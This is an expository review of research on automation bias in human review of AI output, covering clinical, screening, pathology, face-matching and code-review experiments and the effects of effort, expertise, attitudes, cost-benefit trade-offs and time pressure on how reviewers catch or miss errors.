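Reviewers also reject correct advice. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in computerised ordering systems. The students in the prescribing experiment overrode 8% of correct alerts, but all of those alerts concerned serious risks, whereas hospital software also warns about many minor ones.

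An override rate, like an acceptance rate, does not distinguish good alerts from bad. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false. A clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of the time, but would also have ignored every true warning.

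Rejecting good advice helps to explain why people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed fit this pattern, since people usually kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

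In the mammography experiment, the same readers accepted some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones. The system was right on 28 of its 40 suggestions, so someone who accepted them all without looking at an image would have scored 70%. The published percentages imply that inexperienced readers got about 62% right and very experienced readers about 71%. On average, the inexperienced readers did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion.

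Language models can produce a similar gap. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

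People working with AI can outperform unaided people even in routine care, although outperforming the AI alone is harder. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had no more false alarms. Fewer cancers came to light between screenings with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). That rate should have been higher with AI support if it had made radiologists overlook many cancers that the AI failed to mark.

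## Why do wrong suggestions get past reviewers?

Reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion because they want to save effort, because the software has usually been right, or because errors are too rare to keep them alert. The text may also read well, or the reviewer may like AI or know too little to spot the mistake. Several of these causes can affect the same reviewer, and few experiments separate them. Some economists argue that accepting a suggestion unchecked can be a sensible use of time, with no bias involved.

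### Saved effort

Beck and colleagues tested several causes at once in their greenhouse-gas experiment. They recruited people from a website for paid online tasks to check ten figures, supposedly from an AI, against company tables and mark each one as correct or incorrect.

The researchers randomly varied three features of the task, which gave eight groups. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone, counted towards the results. Some participants had also answered six questions about their attitude to AI at least a week earlier.

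| What differed between participants | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Having to type the right value | Slightly fewer corrections: people accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer correct ones |
| Seeing three wrong suggestions first | No clear effect |
| Being able to win a bonus | No clear effect |
| Being sceptical of AI (measured, not assigned) | People caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures |

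People who had to type the right value objected less often, as the effort explanation predicts. But they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, because they rejected fewer correct figures. When the researchers adjusted for age, attitude to AI and other characteristics, accuracy no longer differed between the two groups. The extra typing seems to have made people object only when they had stronger doubts, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Looking up the right value may also have shown some people that the suggestion was correct.

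The abstracts make this result sound worse than it was. Beck and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement", but in the paper itself they describe only "a weak tendency" to report fewer errors. They no longer mention engagement in the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. They still report there that people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, but not that people also rejected fewer correct figures.

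The bonus was a weak test of whether money makes people check more carefully. With one winner in ten, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee.

### Missing knowledge

Participants caught 82% of digit errors but only 31% of rule errors. This gap was much larger than the effect of any feature the researchers varied. Participants did not appear to rush past the errors, since they spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones.

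For one table, the suggestion was correct, but participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see this. Only 21% accepted it. A lack of knowledge can therefore lead reviewers to reject correct suggestions as well as accept wrong ones, and greater suspicion would have led even more participants to reject this one. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot show how many people would have misread the tables unaided.

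Differences in knowledge probably also explain much of the difference between radiologists in the mammography experiment. But even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, so expertise only partly protects against automation bias.

### Attitude to AI

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in the greenhouse-gas experiment, according to both of its abstracts. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

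The evidence for that finding is limited. The researchers knew the attitudes of only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants (44%). They also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables.

Suspicious reviewers also had an advantage in the experiment, because four of the seven figures were wrong. If a more suspicious reviewer caught an extra 10% of the wrong figures but rejected an extra 10% of the correct ones, their accuracy in this experiment would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, it would fall by 9 points. Choosing sceptics as reviewers might therefore reduce missed errors in ordinary work, but it could lead to many needless changes.

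Nor does a low opinion of a machine always protect people from following it, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment showed.

### A good track record and rare errors

Reviewers could reasonably learn from experience that a machine is usually right. The greenhouse-gas experiment found no sign of such learning from experience, since seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful later. However, three suggestions are few, and people could learn only from the errors they noticed.

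In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this more directly by having 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés. Some recruiters had recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had recommendations from one that was right 75% of the time, and some had no AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people having less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves.

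The effect on their decisions was much smaller. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better AI, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. The worse AI's advantage was statistically significant only on a measure that included the recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that this difference would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

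The two groups also read different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Collins points out that this wording could have affected the recruiters more than the figures of 85% and 75%.

Dell'Acqua varied both what participants were told about the software and how often it was wrong, so either could explain the drop in effort. Attention may fade simply because errors are rare, as Bainbridge argued, even if the reviewer has no strong opinion of the software. An experiment could isolate this effect by telling everyone the same thing about the software and varying only how often it was wrong.

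People can also become overconfident after a short run of good work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a standard formula for the highest error rate consistent with k checked drafts, all correct. At 95% confidence, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Twenty correct drafts in a row are consistent with an error rate of up to 14%, so a reviewer who then stopped checking could let through that share of wrong drafts.

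### Fluent answers and the loss of "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure about a fact can sometimes leave a field blank or mark it as unknown, but AI advice may make people less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer.

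The researchers chose these details because online text rarely mentions them, so the language model they used almost always got them wrong. Participants therefore had little to gain from following its advice. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing.

| How participants got the AI's advice | Declined to answer: no AI | Declined to answer: with AI | Declined with money at stake: no AI | Declined with money at stake: with AI |
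|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| On request, from recorded answers | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| On request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with access to the AI answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without the AI. They were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without.

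Making people pay for wrong answers helped a little. They asked for advice less often, and those with AI gave more right answers. But people with AI still lost more money than people without it. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI got 16% of questions right and declined to answer 8%, which leaves 76% wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents a question, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

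These results come from experiments that used film trivia, small payments and an AI that was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would be as reluctant to decline to answer if the advice were usually right. If the effect carries over to medical records, a clinician who cannot remember which of a patient's knees hurt might leave the side blank on an empty form but accept "left" in an AI draft.

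The researchers suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. Their experiments compared having an answer with having none, so they could not separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of having any answer at all. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy wording.

Other research offers indirect support. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and giving people immediate feedback on their answers only partly reduced it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) covers three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people, who could consult an AI while answering reasoning problems. People were less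 accurate with wrong advice than with no AI, yet consulting the AI made them more confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny, overriding their own judgement.

### When accepting without checking is rational

A reviewer who lets an error through may have made a reasonable decision about how to spend their time. Checking is worthwhile when:

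probability of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that 2% of drafts contain an error, a check catches 60% of errors, and each error caught saves 30 minutes of rework. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × 30 minutes, or about 22 seconds. If a check takes a minute, the reviewer saves time overall by accepting drafts unchecked, even though some errors will get through.

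Checking is less valuable when the AI makes fewer errors. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the same check is worth about 2 seconds. Checking is also less valuable when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize errors. At the original 2% error rate, the check would be worth about 11 seconds for a reviewer who would catch only 31% of the errors.

In practice, reviewers can also choose how long to check. Lijo models this by assuming that the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose that finding an error takes an average of k minutes, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the checking time that minimises the total cost is:

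checking time = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = k ÷ (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and q₀ is the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after review | Undercorrection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5% |
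| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 17% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 100% |

When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes per draft, but just as many errors reach the record. The undercorrection rate rises from 8.5% to 42%, even though the reviewer knows the true error rate and chooses the best checking time. A high undercorrection rate therefore does not prove automation bias. The exact pattern depends on Lijo's assumptions. Under some other assumptions about how people find errors, the share of drafts with an error after review would change as the machine improved.

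The model also shows the harm of trusting a machine too much. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the extra errors outweigh this, leaving a net loss equivalent to about 33 minutes. A reviewer who instead believes that errors are ten times as common as they are wastes only about 7 minutes per draft. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers instead of people. When told that a drafting AI made errors at a tenth of its true rate, the reviewers checked fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when they knew the true rate.

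People also check less when they have reason to think an error is unlikely. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI's confident estimates more closely, so spending less time did not mean that they trusted it too much. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar result among hundreds of radiologists, who gave an AI's assessments too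 little weight compared with their own.

The cost-benefit account fits the mammography experiment better than the film experiments. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had no patients to protect, so they had less reason to check than they would in a clinic. In the film experiments, people with AI kept answering at a loss when they could have declined for free. They may have chosen sensibly based on a mistaken belief that the AI was right, but that belief would still need an explanation.

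### When someone else bears the harm

The 22-second figure assumes that the reviewer does the 30 minutes of rework. If a colleague does it and the reviewer loses only two minutes answering a message about the error, the same check is worth about 1.4 seconds to the reviewer. But if the error could injure a patient, and preventing the injury is worth 50 hours of staff time, the check is worth 36 minutes. Skipping a one-minute check may therefore save the reviewer time even when the risk to the patient far outweighs that minute.

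*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's main example, the loss from a failure is twice as large for the institution as for the worker. The worker may then check less than the institution would want, even without any bias or false beliefs about the AI. In the model, a small difference in how well two workers can find errors may also lead one to check carefully and the other not to check at all.

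Reviewers also become harder to motivate as errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI improves. If an employer rewards reviewers for each error they catch, and a one-minute check has a 60% chance of catching an error, the reward must be worth 83 minutes of the reviewer's time to justify the check at a 2% error rate. At a 0.2% error rate, it must be worth about 14 hours.

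An employer also can't easily tell from the results which reviewers check the drafts. At the 2% error rate, a reviewer who checks every draft would produce 99.2% correct records, while one who checks none would produce 98%. The employer would need to audit many records to tell the two apart reliably.

The law can make the people who could prevent the harm pay for some of it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) studies how to divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and its user when relying on a prediction may harm someone else. The division matters because the manufacturer chooses how accurate to make the AI and the user decides how much to rely on it.

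Accountability at work can also give reviewers more reason to check. To study why employees skip checking AI-written material, Kunz and Le ran six experiments with more than 1,300 people, including 160 service workers. They concluded that the main cause was a lack of accountability for checking, ahead of overconfidence in AI or a lack of technical skill. People were also less willing to check when their work was closely tied to their colleagues' work, perhaps because each assumed that someone else would catch the errors. Having reviewers sign a record may therefore do little to encourage careful review if they expect no one to ask about it.

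## What does time pressure do to review?

Reviewers are under time pressure when they have less time for an item than they would choose to take. Most experiments create this pressure with a countdown, whereas in most workplaces it comes from caseload. A shortage of time can make people's own judgement worse, and it can make them follow the machine more often. Separating these two effects resolves much of the apparent conflict between experiments, in which hurried people sometimes do better by following a machine more, sometimes do worse, and sometimes follow it no more than before.

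A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose that a person has to choose between two answers. In a share w of cases they follow the machine, whether or not it is right. In the rest they use their own judgement, which is right with probability p. If the machine is right with probability r, then:

share of correct decisions = w × r + (1 − w) × p

A wrong suggestion survives if the person follows it or makes the same mistake independently:

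undercorrection rate = w + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

In the invented examples below, each arrow runs from ample time to little time.

| Example | Machine is right | Person follows machine | Own judgement is right | Correct decisions | Undercorrection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable machine | 95% | 30% → 80% | 80% → 75% | 85% → 91% | 44% → 85% |
| Unreliable machine | 60% | 30% → 80% | 80% → 75% | 74% → 63% | 44% → 85% |
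| Person follows no more than before | 85% | 30% → 30% | 90% → 80% | 89% → 82% | 37% → 44% |

With the reliable machine, time pressure improves people's decisions overall but nearly doubles the share of wrong suggestions they accept. An experiment that reports only accuracy could therefore show a benefit from time pressure even when people have almost stopped checking the suggestions.

### Countdowns with reliable and unreliable aids

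*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports results similar to the first two rows of the table, from a simulated drone task in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

Another 2009 paper, by Rice and Keller, explains that time pressure improved performance by discouraging people from overruling a highly reliable aid. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under pressure, they complied with it and matched or beat its performance.

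The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports a follow-up that varied both the time and the difficulty of the search. Pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. The model would predict this, because a person who can already find the target gains little by deferring to the aid.

Later work on luggage screening found that time pressure did not increase dependence on an aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had 10 seconds per bag and others had 5. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a weapon. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and the aid did not reduce the drop.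 People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

The researchers suggest that the drone experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. Their own task was also fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable, so participants had little to gain by following it more. That makes this experiment similar to the case in the third row of the table.

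Participants had to uncover each image bit by bit with the mouse, which let the researchers see how they searched. When a bag contained no weapon, people with 5 seconds uncovered less of it before deciding. They also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon, which made them more likely to miss one. This may be partly because participants knew that running out of time counted as clearing the bag.

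Hurried people also did worse when the weapon was in an unexpected place. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was outside that quarter. If reviewers of drafts behave the same way, a hurried clinician who knows that a scribe often gets drug names wrong may check those and miss an error in the family history.

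With a reliable aid, people under time pressure can check less without performing worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made unaided people worse at telling whether a target was present, but it didn't have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less under pressure, and also less when they had the aid. In both of the paper's experiments, people with the aid did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had. Performance held up under pressure because the aid was good, and it would presumably have fallen if the aid had started to fail.

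In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied the task closest in form to approving a suggestion. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they made less accurate decisions and found the work more demanding. The researchers also varied transparency, or how much the display showed about the basis for the recommendation. More transparency improved accuracy but did not undo the harm from time pressure, and the extra information also takes time to read.

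### Advice before or after the person's own look

The effect of time pressure seems to depend on whether people see the advice before or after they look for themselves. In two other luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In one, the machine's advice came before the inspection, and time pressure harmed performance both with and without the aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure harmed only the people working without an aid.

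This suggests that advice can make up for a rushed inspection if the person inspects the image before seeing the advice. But the results come from two separate experiments, so differences between participants may have contributed to the effect. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, also had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. The faces had disappeared by then, so participants could not look again.

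The published averages give these results:

| Viewing time | Right before seeing the verdict | Right afterwards | Changed their answer | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The system helped most when people had only 2 seconds, and it cut the gap in accuracy between the 2-second and 10-second conditions by about half. People also changed their answers more often under pressure, which the researchers describe as greater reliance. But hurried people were wrong more often at first, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. A rough calculation suggests people switched to the system's answer in about half of these disagreements with 2 seconds and in slightly under half with 10. Most of the extra changes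 therefore seem to come from worse first answers rather than a greater willingness to defer.

The apparent effect of time pressure on accepting the system's errors, shown in the last column, was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found the same general pattern but no significant effects.

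People's confidence in their first answer better predicted whether a wrong verdict would sway them. When the system was wrong, people changed their answer to match it in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, 15% where they had said "probably" and 7% where they had said "definitely". Rushing may make reviewers easier to mislead if it leaves them guessing.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people an AI's recommendation and explanation before they answered with showing them after a first answer. Other participants had no AI or a random mixture of these conditions. All of them solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. Under time pressure, participants had one timer counting down the whole session and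 another to hurry them through each puzzle.

In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure throughout. Under pressure, those who saw the recommendation first followed more of its errors and worked faster than people in the other groups. The researchers did not see this pattern among people without time pressure.

A smaller experiment with 159 people turned time pressure on and off every five minutes. The pressure changed people's behaviour when they first experienced it, and they kept working in much the same way after it stopped. A reviewer might carry habits from a busy morning into a quiet afternoon, although the experiment followed people for only 20 minutes. In both experiments, people who followed wrong advice more readily in the first half also tended to do so in the second.

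Asking people for their own judgement first does not guarantee that they will avoid relying too much on advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who added time pressure to tasks in which people gave an answer before receiving advice. Reliance on the advice rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the task and on which stage the researchers rushed. A plausible reason is that people readily abandon a weak answer formed in a hurry, but stick with their first answer when they have no time to reconsider it.

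The best order may reverse with longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read documents, some unreliable or conflicting, and write an essay defending a decision about a civic issue. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a language model during the first third of the task, the last third, throughout, or not at all.

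People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when the time limit was 10 minutes, but worse ones when it was 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of people who began alone but did little for those who had started with the model. In the 30-minute version, those who had started with the model also remembered less of the documents.

These results conflict less with the screening experiments than they appear to. People can form a useful first opinion of a bag in a few seconds. Ten minutes is probably too short to read a pile of documents, weigh them and write an essay, so people who worked alone had too little to build on. The essay task also tested how well people gathered and combined arguments, not how well they caught mistakes in a finished text.

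The result most relevant to reviewing drafts is probably that extra time helped only a little when participants had started with the model early. If this carries over, giving clinicians more time with a finished note may help less than expected, because they will spend it working from the machine's version. This is conjecture, since the experiment did not ask anyone to review a record. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between conditions, so asking reviewers whether they had enough time to think may not reveal the problem.

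### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that put trained medical staff under a countdown and counted how often wrong advice led them to change a correct judgement. The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

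Participants first made the estimates alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again, each with an AI's estimate beside it. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system, trained on one of the three image collections in the study. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since 25% is the proportion of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, someone crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, which is about 7% of all the estimates made with AI.

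| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error of all estimates with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average error of all estimates without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |

The countdown did not change the number of overturned judgements, but people relied more on the AI, as measured by a version of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of a change. A separate statistical model estimated how much the AI's figure and the person's own earlier figure each contributed to the final answer, and it gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

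Greater reliance on the AI does not necessarily overturn more judgements on this measure, because only a move across the 25% line counts. Suppose a tissue sample has 20% tumour cells, the pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's estimate is 60%. A pathologist who moves halfway towards the AI's estimate will answer 40%, and one who moves three quarters of the way will answer 50%. Each counts as one overturned judgement, but the second has a larger error. Rosbach and colleagues similarly attribute the larger errors to hurried experts aligning themselves more closely with wrong advice.

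However, the evidence for the larger errors is weak. There were only 19 cases in each condition, so the researchers described the difference without testing it statistically. If the cases are treated as independent, the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about −4 to +21 percentage points, which includes zero. The identical counts are also weak evidence of no change, since they are compatible with a true rise or fall of about four percentage points in a rate of only 7%.

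The increase in reliance is better supported, because it was statistically significant and is based on all 28 participants. Greater reliance also had a benefit, because the AI was helpful on average. Using AI reduced the average error of estimates by about 3 points with the countdown and about 2 points without the countdown, but the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

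Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

Another weakness is that nobody made the estimates twice without AI, so some of the 38 overturned judgements and some of the 29 corrected ones may be ordinary variation between sittings.

Rosbach and colleagues also question whether their countdown resembles real time pressure. Pathologists usually have a stack of slides to finish by the end of the day, rather than a time limit for each slide.

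### Caseload, fatigue and interruption

A reviewer with a heavy caseload can choose which items to hurry, but with a countdown on each item, they have to hurry every item equally. Suppose a clinician has an hour to review 30 notes. They could spend two minutes on each, or five minutes on each of the ten most complicated and 30 seconds on each of the rest. The second plan may catch more of the serious errors if the clinician can tell which notes are risky. If they can't, some of the worst errors may be in the notes that get 30 seconds.

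A reviewer with a large caseload can also leave some items unread, which participants in a countdown experiment have little reason to do. These experiments could therefore underestimate the harm of overwork as well as overestimate it.

Fatigue is a separate problem from time pressure, since a tired reviewer may have plenty of time. Some field evidence comes from airport security, where European rules require X-ray screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month study by Buser, Schwaninger, Sauer and Sterchi at an international airport. In it, 22 screeners inspected cabin baggage for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes.

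When the workload was low or average, the screeners in the long sessions kept detecting threats as well as before. When it was high, they sped up and detected fewer threats as the session went on. They were searching images, not approving a machine's suggestions, but they were professionals doing their normal job, so the result is more useful for planning workloads than the results of most countdown experiments.

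Interruptions may impair review by making reviewers forget details. A clinician called away between the consultation and the review could later read the draft slowly and still miss that it omits an allergy, because they have forgotten the allergy themselves. Participants in the countdown experiments stayed on one task, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of any such effect.

### What happened when programmers' output doubled

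The most detailed field evidence on caseload comes from software. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague can comment on, ask to have changed or approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year by using AI.

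Over ten months, the number of pull requests at the company grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
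| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the additional work got what was left over.

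The number of pull requests with no human review rose faster than the percentage did, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 the total had grown to 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, roughly a ninefold increase.

Managers' decisions, as well as caseload, reduced human review. The company brought in automated reviewers around the time of the announcement and later let some changes through on automatic approval. The evidence also comes from only one company, with no similar company for comparison.

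The fall seems to reflect less attention to all pull requests rather than special trust in AI. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled ones also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or closure.

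*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for those that did not. If pull requests have become longer, counting comments per line exaggerates the decline, but the fall among those without AI again suggests a general shortage of attention.

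Some teams respond by using AI for the reviewing as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, 79% of developers reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention most. The interviews suggest that teams adopted AI review because of growing volume, but the results do not show that it solves the volume problem. AI review also creates more suggestions to check, and 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

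At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier one fell slightly. This is the strongest evidence that the thinner review did no harm, since one might expect the share to rise if reviewers had been letting much more bad code through.

But the number of reverts can grow while the share of pull requests reverted falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth.

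Developers can also repair a faulty change without undoing it. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or new ones introduced with AI. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the data did not show whether a fix concerned the same files.

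A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Much of the growth came in the last few months of the study, which left little time for slow problems to appear.

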